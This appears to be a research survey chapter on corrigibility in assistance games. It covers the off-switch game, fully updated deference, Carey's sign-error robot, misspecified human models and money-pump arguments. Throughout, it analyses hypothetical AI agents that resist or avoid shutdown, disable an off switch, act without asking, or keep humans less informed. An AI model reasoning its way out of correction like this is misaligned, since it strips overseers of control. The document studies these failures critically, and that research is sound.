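The parameter $\beta$ measures how unreliable the human is. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the human becomes rational, and as it grows, the human's choice approaches a coin flip. With $\beta=10$, the human allows an action worth 1 about 52 percent of the time and an action worth 50 about 99 percent of the time.

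Their second theorem assumes that the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. It holds for this human and for other smooth patterns of error:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(\text{correction})$$

Here $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, the rate at which approval becomes more likely as the action gets better. A correction occurs when the human overrules the robot's best guess, by stopping an action the robot expected to be good or allowing one it expected to be bad.

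The proof uses a standard fact about a normally distributed $U$:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\pi(U)]=\mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)]+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$$

The left side is the value of waiting. If $\mu$ is positive, the robot's alternative is to act, which is worth $\mu$. Subtracting this leaves $-\mu(1-\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)])$ plus the variance term, where $1-\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)]$ is the probability that the human stops the robot. If $\mu$ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, so the first term is $-|\mu|$ times the probability that the human lets the action through. In both cases, the probability is that of the human overruling the robot's guess, which gives the formula.

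The second term of $\Delta$, $|\mu|\Pr(\text{correction})$, is the robot's expected loss from deferring if corrections were independent of $U$. The first term is what it gains because corrections depend on $U$. That gain is large when the robot is very uncertain about $U$ and the human's choices respond closely to how good the action is. If the human were on average more likely to approve worse actions, $\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$ would be negative and the robot would never defer.

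Some numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Suppose the robot expects the action to be worth 10. The human perceives its true worth with a normally distributed error and allows the action if it looks better than nothing. The theorem then gives these values of $\Delta$:

| | Human's typical error 4 | Human's typical error 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's uncertainty $\sigma=30$ | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Robot's uncertainty $\sigma=3$ | −0.1 | −3.9 |

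The uncertain robot defers even to a very unreliable human, while the confident robot won't defer to one who is ten times as accurate. The confident robot thinks the action has less than a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful, but the human would stop it more than 2 percent of the time.

The bottom right cell matches an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is quite clear, so $\sigma$ is small. Something may be wrong with its driving, but a toddler could hardly tell what, so the human's error is large. They conclude that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler "a big red off switch." The car ignores the toddler and the hotel robot consults Alice because each expects this to be best for its passenger or user.

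*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) makes explicit that the theory does not aim at blind obedience. A self-driving car should give way if its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but a robot with a perfect model of what people want can always do better than one that follows every order. Disobeying is reasonable when the robot's confidence is justified. But the formula contains only the robot's own estimates of $\mu$, $\sigma$ and the human's reliability, so a robot that mistakes a competent adult for a toddler will disable the switch as readily as if it were right.

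Uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to let itself be switched off, but too much makes the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of what they want. Customers did best when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Additional uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but left customers worse off, and the loss was greater when the robot had four or eight actions to choose from instead of one.

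Benavoli and colleagues re-prove these results in a setting closer to machine learning. They object that the original analysis didn't fully use game theory, and that a 2017 reformulation by Wängberg and colleagues was artificial because its irrational human tries to *minimize* utility and its robot never learns anyone's preferences. In their version, the human sends the robot a series of preferences between options, and the robot fits a model of the human's utility to them before deciding whether to defer. The robot always stays under supervision if the human is rational, but if the human's reasoning has limits, it does so only if it represents its own uncertainty about the utility function. A standard neural network that outputs a single best estimate doesn't represent this uncertainty. They also prove that, in the variants they study, the human has nothing to gain by lying to the robot.

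### Agents that turn down free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their first theorem to Good's theorem that free information never has negative expected value. Neth objects that Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. He considers three kinds of agent that can rationally turn down free information, and argues that such an agent may have no incentive to find out what Alice wants.

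One is a risk-averse agent. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, such an agent gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose an action is worth either 10 or −10, with equal probability, and the human's reply is wrong 20 percent of the time. Waiting yields 10 with probability 0.4, nothing with probability 0.5, and −10 with probability 0.1. The expected utility is 3, so a maximizer waits.

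In one version of Buchak's theory, the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Waiting then scores −10 + 0.81 × 10 + 0.16 × 10 = −0.3. Switching off scores 0, so this agent switches itself off without asking. This failure is harmless here, but if acting were the safe option and stopping were the gamble, the same agent would act without asking.

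Some decision rules for agents with imprecise probabilities also recommend avoiding free information. Such an agent might put the chance that Alice likes the hotel somewhere between 40 and 70 percent without settling on a number. Designers could want an agent like this where they lack the evidence for exact probabilities.

The third is an agent that doubts its own updating. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so real systems will at best approximate it, and any physical system can malfunction. Neth has proved elsewhere that if an agent gives any nonzero probability to updating incorrectly, then in some situation maximizing expected utility requires it to reject information.

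These objections are more serious when the human's reply can mislead the robot, as it could in the risk-averse example. In the original game, a rational human's reply always reveals whether $U$ is positive, so waiting is at least as good as the alternatives whatever $U$ is. A risk-averse agent therefore has no reason to act without waiting, and neither does one with imprecise probabilities. The robot's doubts about its own updating don't matter either if the switch simply cuts the power, because the robot then has nothing to interpret. The "some situation" in Neth's result also need not involve an off-switch.

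One answer is to avoid building risk-averse machines. Neth replies that many people are risk-averse and might want machines that act for them to be risk-averse too. If he is right, designers may have to choose between an assistant that shares its user's attitude to risk and one with a guaranteed incentive to ask.

### Misleading answers

Neth's other objection applies even to an agent that satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem. The first theorem assumes that Alice's answer perfectly reflects her preferences. But the robot might mishear her, or she might be lying, deceiving herself, or answering strategically. Designers can't easily make a robot ignore these possibilities, because it needs an accurate model of human psychology for much of its other work.

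Return to the confident robot, with a range from −10 to 90, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she wants. Asking is worth

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45-0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5=40.5-41\varepsilon$$

Booking at once is worth 40, so the robot books without asking if more than about 1.2 percent of answers are misleading. For the first robot, whose range is −40 to 60, asking is worth $18-26\varepsilon$ and booking is worth 10, so it keeps asking until about 31 percent of answers are misleading. But for any error rate above zero, a robot that is confident enough will not defer.

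Neth explains that an agent that values free information can still refuse to ask, because deferring also requires the robot to do what Alice says. Suppose 2 percent of answers are misleading and the confident robot hears "no." It now thinks there is an 84 percent chance that Alice doesn't want the hotel. It would still prefer to book, because a mistaken booking loses 5 on average while a mistaken refusal loses 45, so booking has an expected utility of about 2.8. The robot would ask Alice if it were free to act against her answer.

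The second theorem already allowed for human error and implied that a robot might refuse to defer, so the toddler's car and Neth's hotel robot illustrate much the same point. Neth's example adds that even an adult who is right 98 percent of the time can lose control of the decision.

One could reply that the robot is acting correctly, given its beliefs. Neth agrees that this looks acceptable if the robot's prior is reasonable, but says the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from worrying about the prior. Designers who couldn't write down the right utility function would instead build a robot that defers whatever its prior. If answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, which may be as hard to get right as the utility function.

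Russell also argues that rare failures could be serious. He imagines a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that is confident in such a plan and slightly doubtful about people's answers may carry it out without asking.

Neth's arguments count heavily against the word "provably" in Russell's phrase "provably beneficial AI." The assumptions strong enough to prove that a machine always defers may not hold for real machines, and weaker assumptions don't prove much. But the arguments don't show that uncertain machines will usually resist shutdown. The first robot in the hotel example would tolerate a user who gave the wrong answer almost a third of the time.

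### When the machine knows things the human doesn't

So far the human has known everything relevant about the proposed action. Garber and colleagues remove this assumption and keep the others: the human is rational, the payoffs are shared, asking carries no penalty, and there is only one round. They call the result the partially observable off-switch game.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which code it has. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it has a payoff of 0:

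| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. She should refuse on version 1.0, where 3 and −5 average to −1, and accept on version 2.0, where −1 and 5 average to 2. The expected payoff is 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, so she accepts on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The legacy code yields 3 or −1 and the modern code yields 5 or 0, for an expected payoff of 7/4. This is the only optimal pair of policies, and under it the assistant sometimes runs code without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational.

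Garber and colleagues prove that the original result still holds if the person knows everything the assistant knows, so the assistant can always defer at no loss. If the assistant knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Between these two cases, the assistant does not always defer more as the person learns more.

A variant of the example shows why. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

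| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask and for her to accept only on version 2.0, which gives an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run code A without asking and to ask about code B, which she refuses only on version 1.0. The extra information helps them both by raising the expected payoff to 4/3, but the assistant now defers less. Because the person has better information, it is more useful for the assistant's question to signal that the code is type B, and the signal is clear only if the assistant stops asking about type A.

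If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed before it acts, it can always defer to her. But when it can send only a limited set of messages, Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding a single message turns an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does. Even if the person infers nothing from being asked, giving her more information can lower the payoff for both, which could give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

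Garber and colleagues argue that the assistant's behavior in these examples can be a problem even though it maximizes the human's payoff by definition, because the payoff function in the model may not capture everything the person cares about. An assistant that skips the question to gain 3/4 of a unit of measured payoff could be giving up something the measure leaves out, including the person's chance to notice that the measure is wrong. They leave open how often games like theirs arise in practice.

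*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a different approach in an adapted version of the same game. The designers give the assistant a small set of additional utilities, which are enough to guarantee that it is corrigible in this game, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. They count the switch as working only if the assistant ends up off whenever it waits and the human tells it to stop. The assistant still maximizes, but it leaves the switch alone because of the added utilities, whereas Russell's robot does so only as long as it expects to learn something from the human's decision.

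## When the uncertainty runs out or the prior is wrong

An agent that can learn about its objective without deferring may eventually have no reason left to defer. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) puts it, deference is "hostage to the information architecture." Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on an AI alignment reference site, adds that if an agent expects to finish learning later, it may have a reason to resist shutdown now.

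### The sixth option

In Arbital's example, an agent has three candidate utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, each with probability 1/3. No outcome is close to the best for all three. The humans have a true utility function $V$, which they pursue when left to themselves. The agent believes that their behavior is a guide to its own objective. If $U_2$ is the right candidate, for example, it expects the humans to pursue some $V_2$ that does fairly well under $U_2$.

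The agent begins by acting mostly on $U_1$, and its programmers start walking toward the shutdown button. It takes this as evidence against $U_1$ and now gives $U_2$ and $U_3$ a probability of 1/2 each. It can carry on with $U_1$, switch to $U_2$, switch to $U_3$, maximize the average of $U_2$ and $U_3$, or shut down and leave the world to the humans. Let $u$ be the best outcome it can reach by maximizing the average, and let $v_2$ and $v_3$ be what the humans would bring about if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were right. The agent prefers shutting down to maximizing the average when

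$$\tfrac12U_2(u)+\tfrac12U_3(u)<\tfrac12U_2(v_2)+\tfrac12U_3(v_3)$$

Suppose the agent can score 100 on either function by pursuing it alone, but then scores 0 on the other, and any compromise averages 50. If the humans would score 60 on whichever function is right, the agent shuts down, even though it is much better at optimizing than they are. Having more candidates lowers the score the humans have to beat. With a hundred equally likely candidates of this kind, a guess would average 1.

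But the agent has a sixth option, which is to avoid shutdown, gather evidence until it has learned all it can, and then optimize. If it expects to identify the right function with probability $p$, this option is worth $100p$. When $p$ is above 0.6, that is better than shutting down. The agent can prefer this option before it has learned anything, because it can predict that it will know more later. It can't predict which candidate the evidence will favor, or it would already favor that one.

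Freedman and Gleave found a milder version of this in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, which extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds and gives the robot two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly infers that the first action is bad, but the second might be good and 99 rounds remain, so it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and then proposes the second action. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human reply "wait." An order to shut off then implies that neither action is worth taking, so the robot has no reason to stay on. They also point out that their disobedient robots usually pause or ask again instead of carrying out the rejected plan. Arbital's agent is more worrying because it can learn without asking and intends to act on what it learns.

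Making the agent believe that it cannot find out which candidate is right might block the sixth option, but Arbital argues that this would also remove the agent's reason to defer. The agent defers because it expects the humans to behave differently depending on which candidate is right, and then it can learn which one is right by watching them. If the humans would behave the same way under $U_2$ and $U_3$, and that behavior scores well on both, a more capable agent could probably find something that scores even higher on both. And if the right candidate has nothing to do with the humans, the agent has no reason to listen to them. It will average over whatever uncertainty it can't resolve, which makes it equivalent to a fixed-objective agent.

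Tying the objective more closely to the programmers doesn't help either. According to Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, a sufficiently advanced agent with such an objective would by default take the programmers apart to learn everything about them, update on the results, and go ahead.

### Two ways the learning can end

Let $T$ be the utility function the agent acts on once it has learned all it can. If $T$ is the same as $V$, the agent's refusal to shut down may do no harm. In the example, the humans would score 60 by their own standard and the agent would score close to 100, so they would lose about 40 by switching it off. Arbital accepts that refusal may be harmless in this case. Designers who knew how to write a prior that reliably led to $V$ could tell the agent to improve itself as fast as it liked, and it would be careful wherever care served $V$.

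If $T$ differs from $V$, the agent will be as hard to stop as a fixed-objective agent that started with $T$. It will also resist changes to its prior, because a different prior would lead it to an objective other than $T$.

This can happen simply because the candidates are functions that the designers managed to write down, and $V$ is not among them. Under Bayes' rule, a candidate that starts at probability zero stays there. Suppose that each action the agent observes had probability 0.3 according to $U_2$, 0.2 according to $U_3$ and 0.9 according to $V$. After 20 actions, the agent favors $U_2$ over $U_3$ by more than 3,000 to 1. It is nearly certain of a function that predicts people badly, because the only alternative it considered predicts them worse. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, observe that methods of this kind assess which hypothesis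 is correct but not whether any of them is. Planning for the worst candidate instead of the average one would not add $V$ to the candidates.

A prior can also do damage without ruling anything out. In the block-building game, nobody could stop the robot that took people's moves at face value if it began more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot "short-term incorrigible," and it needs only a few moves to finish building.

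Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, argues that fully updated deference is not a strong objection to objective uncertainty. In his view, the example works because the agent assigns $V$ zero probability, an error that any advocate of the approach would want to avoid. If $V$ is instead one of the three candidates, the agent refuses to shut down because it expects to do better than the humans by their own standard. He argues that people should want it to refuse if that expectation is correct, and that more capable agents should be wrong less often.

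Vendrov concludes that the trouble comes instead from the prior and from competition, since developers may select systems more for their ability to act effectively than for the accuracy of their beliefs. He does not endorse the approach, and he thinks it may replace a hard problem with an impossible one.

His argument is convincing for agents that are mistaken only about ordinary facts. But an agent interprets evidence about people's values using its prior and its model of how people behave, and becoming more capable does not correct either one. For example, if an agent is wrongly certain that people want $T$, it cannot discover the mistake by thinking harder.

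Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Vendrov with a related point. Many researchers became interested in corrigibility because it seemed to offer a fallback if nobody could get value learning right. They expect the prior to be wrong, so assuming it is right leaves out the case they care about. Uncertainty about utility does not provide that fallback, because someone still has to write down a learning procedure that would reach the right answer with unlimited data.

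Christiano allows for some optimism if the limit is far away. He understood from a conversation with Russell that Russell thinks cognitive science may be able to keep up with AI, so that the best available prior is always good enough for the machines that exist at the time. Vendrov also finds this attractive, because even imperfect value learning would let people safely use more capable systems and give them more time for further research. On that view, fully updated deference remains a problem for the most capable machines, but the approach can still be useful before then.

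### Russell's exchange with Yudkowsky

Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) retells the argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color but doesn't know which color that is. Its programmers argue that it should let them switch it off, because a universe run by people would at least contain plenty of that color. The AI instead asks them their favorite color, learns that it is red, and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain only about the color, so it had no reason to consult people about whether to make paperclips.

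Alexander published replies from Russell and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had raised the objection. Russell mainly complained that the AI in the story is certain of a very bad utility function, which could happen only if its prior gave probability zero to everything except paperclips in three colors. An agent that starts from a weak prior should act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answered that the agent doesn't have to become certain. It stops investigating when it expects to find no more evidence worth collecting, and then maximizes the average of the remaining candidate utility functions. He believes this average would be far from human values for any learning rule that anyone currently knows how to state.

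Russell also applied the off-switch theorem to the sixth option. He argued that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the agent should propose it and let people say no, unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless. This is a good reply if the agent's prior includes a utility function under which observing could do harm, but in Arbital's example it doesn't. Both remaining candidates assign close to 100 to observing and then optimizing, and 60 to shutting down, so a rational human would have no reason to say no. If the humans said no anyway, the agent would have to attribute their refusal to human error.

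His third reply was about priors that narrowly miss the truth. If the agent maximizes a function that differs from the true one by 0.1 percent, so that people get at least 99.9 percent of the utility they could have had, they will probably still be much better off than they would be on their own. That is surely right if people lose only 0.1 percent of that utility. But a function can be correct almost everywhere and still produce a terrible result when an agent maximizes it. In the railway example, the agent chose the crash even though its utility function was right about three of the four states.

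They came closest to agreeing on whether learning values is better than writing them down. Alexander had said this moves the problem up a level, because someone now has to write the rules for inferring values and get them right the first time. Russell compared it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where a proven algorithm is obviously progress over guessing. Yudkowsky granted that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said an AI built with a perfect rule wouldn't need correcting, and one built with a flawed rule wouldn't let anyone correct the flaw.

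According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky's argument holds if the AI can become wrong about people's values in a way that nobody can correct, and Russell's holds if it can't.

### Features the robot doesn't know about

*Should Robots be Obedient?*, an earlier paper by Russell with Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, also studied wrong models of people. In each round of its game, the human orders the robot to take one of 10 actions, and the robot either obeys or takes a different one. An action's reward is a weighted sum of 10 features, and only the human knows the weights, $\theta$. The human sometimes gives a poor order, choosing action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(a)/\beta}$, where $R(a)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is 2. The robot estimates the weights from the orders so far and takes the action that looks best.

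The study measures obedience, the probability that the robot follows an order, and "autonomy advantage," how much more reward the robot earns than it would have by following the order. With a correct model, the advantage grows over time and obedience falls, until the robot follows only the orders that are best. The less rational the human, the larger the eventual advantage, but the robot takes longer to reach it because the orders are noisier evidence.

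If the robot's model lacks some of the features the human cares about, the robot is less obedient than it should be, and its advantage over a robot that does whatever people say can become negative. If the model has extra, irrelevant features, the robot is more obedient than it would be with the true model and still eventually reaches the maximum advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features.

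A missing feature can lead to disobedience. For example, a car might rate three routes on speed and comfort, with scores of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever weights the car puts on the two features, one of the outer routes does at least as well as the middle one. If a passenger asks for the middle route because it passes a pharmacy, no weights can explain the request, so the car treats it as a mistake, even if the passenger repeats it.

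The results are more encouraging when the robot is wrong only about how rational the human is. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the observed orders most probable, takes the same actions whatever value of $\beta$ it assumes. A wrong $\beta$ multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. But it can change the actions of the Bayesian robot that would be optimal with a correct model, because $\beta$ affects how heavily the orders count relative to that robot's prior. The guarantee for the maximum likelihood robot covers only errors about the amount of noise and still assumes that people's errors follow the formula.

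Designers can also test whether a maximum likelihood robot is missing features. A robot with the right features should follow almost any order when that order is its only evidence. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey the first ten orders regardless and check whether it would have followed each one based on that order alone. If it often wouldn't have, it probably lacks features and should keep obeying. In simulations, this test increased the robot's reward when features were missing and did not reduce it in the long run when none were.

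### A sign error

The test assumes that the rest of the robot works. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that represents a good action and a bad one as a single action, and always performs the bad one. When the human orders the good action, the order matches the robot's prediction perfectly, so the robot passes the test and then performs the bad action for as long as it runs. If the good action was shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

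Carey's main example is a robot with a correct prior over $\theta$ and a possible bug in its reward function. The parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the human knows which. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth $2-52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta=0$ and −50 if $\theta=1$. There is a 10 percent chance that the programmers got a sign wrong and wrote $2+52\theta$. The faulty robot rates the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers it to the safe one whatever $\theta$ is. However uncertain the robot is about $\theta$, the human's advice has no value to it, because nothing the human says about $\theta$ could change its choice.

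In 5 percent of cases the robot is faulty, $\theta$ is 1, and the human loses 50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.45, so the human expects to lose about 1.05 by using the robot even if those cases all go perfectly. An off-switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, since the faulty robot will disobey for the same reason it causes the loss.

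Carey then supposes that the programmers have hard-coded the robot to shut down when told to. The human can now order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway. This strategy is worth 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the state in which the switch works, it will, and the game is a losing one again.

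The obvious fixes fail too. If the programmers add a large reward for shutting down, the robot shuts itself down even when it is working properly, and the game is worth 0. They could instead make the robot indifferent by giving it the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. The robot then stays where people can switch it off if avoiding the switch would leave it even slightly worse off. But if avoiding the switch brings a small gain, perhaps because the robot can use the switch's hardware for something else, it avoids the switch and the human loses.

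None of this contradicts the theorems about the off-switch game, which assume that the robot's posterior over $\theta$ is correct. Carey invented his numbers to illustrate the point, so they aren't evidence of how often such errors would occur. Vendrov answers that a bug in the source code can ruin almost any approach to alignment. That is fair, but Carey had already argued that a shutdown button is meant for when everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the prior and the reward function being free of errors. He would prefer a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, along with some incentive for the robot to keep it. He thinks this is feasible within assistance games, but he doesn't say how.

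### The model of human behavior

Programmers can look for sign errors, but it is harder to check the agent's model of how people's behavior relates to what they want. Suppose the traveler from the holiday example books a city every year. A museum-goer who chooses well would do this, and so would a hiker who always picks the wrong holiday. Since both explanations predict the same bookings, no number of bookings can change their relative probabilities from those in the prior. A sensible prior would favor the museum-goer. But people do make systematic mistakes, and an agent that assumed otherwise would conclude that everyone who fails to save for old age wants to be poor.

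Christiano isolates this difficulty in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. He gives the designers unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks them to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considers even this version far from solved. Better predictions don't help, because a machine that predicts people perfectly and copies them does no better than they do. To improve on them, it needs a model of their mistakes to determine which parts of their behavior to discard. Christiano doubts that such a model is any easier to write down than a complete model of human behavior. Simple models of error have worked in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but he expects them to fail for decisions like how to design a city.

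*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reviews some of the formal results to the same effect. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward function and how their behavior depends on it. Designers therefore have to assume a model of behavior or learn one from other data. In 2022 Skalse and Abate showed that assuming a wrong model almost always leads to a wrong reward function. A 2023 result for problems with continuous actions shows that arbitrarily small errors in the model of behavior can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, though typical errors may do much less damage. Human irrationality does not cause the trouble by itself. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that things are still mostly fine if the robot knows exactly how the person is irrational and its prior is broad enough.

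Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who spent two summers at Russell's center in Berkeley, objects that too many parts of the design have to be right at once. Besides a model of human mistakes, the agent needs a way to identify the person whose preferences it is supposed to learn. The designers have to specify that person in terms of a world model that the agent hasn't formed yet. If the specification is slightly off, the agent may learn the "preferences" of something that isn't the person.

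Turner made these criticisms in a review of *Human Compatible*, while acknowledging that an outline of a research program can't be expected to solve every problem in advance. He considers a different design more robust, in which the agent estimates how highly a person would rate each action after long reflection, then takes the action with the highest estimate. He expects that errors in these estimates would almost certainly not turn the agent against people's interests. That seems too confident, because picking the highest estimate favors actions that the agent has overrated, an example of Goodhart's law.

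The first complaint, that the function an agent maximizes differs from what people want, still applies. In Russell's design, people write a prior and a model of human behavior instead of the utility function, and an error in either can give the agent the wrong objective. A broader prior would solve part of the problem. Vendrov notes that a prior giving some probability to every function a computer program could express is easy to describe, though reasoning with it could be intractable. But even that prior would include both the museum-goer who chooses well and the hiker who chooses badly, and the agent could not distinguish them without being told how people make mistakes.

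## Whether preferences fit one utility function

Russell's design infers people's utility functions from their behavior, so even a perfect model of human error helps only if people have utility functions. Some critics of expected utility doubt that they do, and some also doubt that a rational agent needs one. If these critics are right, a broader prior over utility functions would not fix the design, because no utility function would represent people's preferences.

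### The sure-loss argument

The usual defense of expected utility starts from the conditions, or axioms, behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's result. One is transitivity, which rules out preferences that run in a circle. The others are:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Independence:** a preference for A over B survives when both are mixed with the same chance of some third option.
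- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, a gamble between A and C is better than B when A is likely enough and worse when C is likely enough.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. According to the sure-loss, or "money-pump", argument, an agent that violates them can end up paying for something it could have kept for free.

Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a professor who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full professorship. The professor starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for the assistant professorship, $20 more to exchange that for the associate professorship, and another $20 to return to the full professorship,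 losing $60 in total.

A professor who foresaw this would stop after the first trade, so Gustafsson changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to end the matter and let the professor keep the full professorship for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if the professor refuses that too, the assistant post. The professor would accept the assistant post after refusing the associate one, but prefers the associate post and so would take it when it was offered. The professor would rather pay $20 and stay a full professor than become an associate, and so pays, although turning down all three offers would have kept the full professorship for free.

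Gustafsson finds money pumps against agents who violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but only something close to one for continuity. In the pump for completeness, which is disputed, a traveler has a mountain holiday and can't rank it against a city one. She is offered the city holiday in exchange for hers, and then a slightly worse mountain holiday in exchange for the city one. If she can't rank those two either, her preferences allow her to accept both trades and end up with a worse version of what she had.

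She can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she gave up earlier. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite a 2023 result by Petersen that a suitable rule for choosing over time makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable to money pumps. Gustafsson's argument excludes rules that consider past options, because it assumes that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach. Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions. He thinks one of the assumptions behind the argument for completeness is probably false. Gustafsson's assumption is hard to impose on machines, since designers can easily have a machine remember what it turned down.

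### From sure losses to predictions about AI

Some researchers use the argument to predict how advanced AI will behave. They reason that developers will work hard to make their systems competent and that being exploitable makes a system less competent, so advanced systems will act like expected utility maximizers. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, objects to every step of this reasoning.

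Bales begins with continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of some outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of it. That may be unwise, but it isn't a sure loss. He suspects that the argument for completeness does succeed for his purpose of modeling how AI systems behave.

He also doubts that advanced AI will avoid every money pump. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences like the professor's. A money pump does harm only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can make the right offers. Such an adversary could instead use false information or economic power, which also work against a perfect maximizer. Satisfying the axioms in every case would also take computation and effort that developers could use for other abilities.

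Finally, Bales argues that the prediction is empty without some limit on what the utility function can be, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. Suppose an agent pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. It looks like the victim of a money pump, but all three trades are optimal if its utility function assigns the most utility to a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third.

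Bales accepts the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems toward behaving more like expected utility maximizers, especially in situations they often encounter. That seems right, and designers can still drop an axiom when they have a good reason.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

The most common reason for dropping completeness is that people's preferences seem to violate it. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equal. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. The student could learn that he would be slightly more useful to the Free French than he had thought and still have no preference. If the options had been equal, any small improvement to one would have made it the better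 choice.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) gives the usual defense of completeness, that "people, in the end, make choices." That is true, but someone who chooses by tossing a coin hasn't shown a preference. A minority of philosophers think such choices are hard only because people lack some knowledge. Wang disagrees, since the student could know exactly what would follow from each choice and still find neither better.

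An agent that is unsure which utility function is right is in a different position. Suppose the holiday-booking agent from earlier has these three options and gives each type of traveler a probability of one half:

| Destination | Utility if hiker | Utility if museum-goer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Mountains with free breakfast | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| City | 0 | 10 | 5 |

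The free breakfast is enough to put the mountains ahead of the city, 6 to 5. But the agent would do better to ask which type of traveler it has, since it could then expect 10.5.

Now suppose the traveler prefers the mountains with breakfast to the mountains without it, but has no preference between either of them and the city, however long she thinks about it. No utility function fits her preferences. It would have to give the city the same number as each mountain holiday, so the two mountain holidays would have equal numbers even though she prefers the one with breakfast. None of the answers the agent expects to its question is correct. If she truthfully replies "neither," the agent has to treat her reply as a tie or a mistake. It can't be a tie, because adding breakfast would then make her prefer the mountains to the city.

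The hiker's and museum-goer's columns can still describe the traveler if she prefers one option to another only when it scores higher in both. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) reviews work that represents rational incomplete preferences in this way, by sets of expected utilities. The uncertain agent instead averages the two columns.

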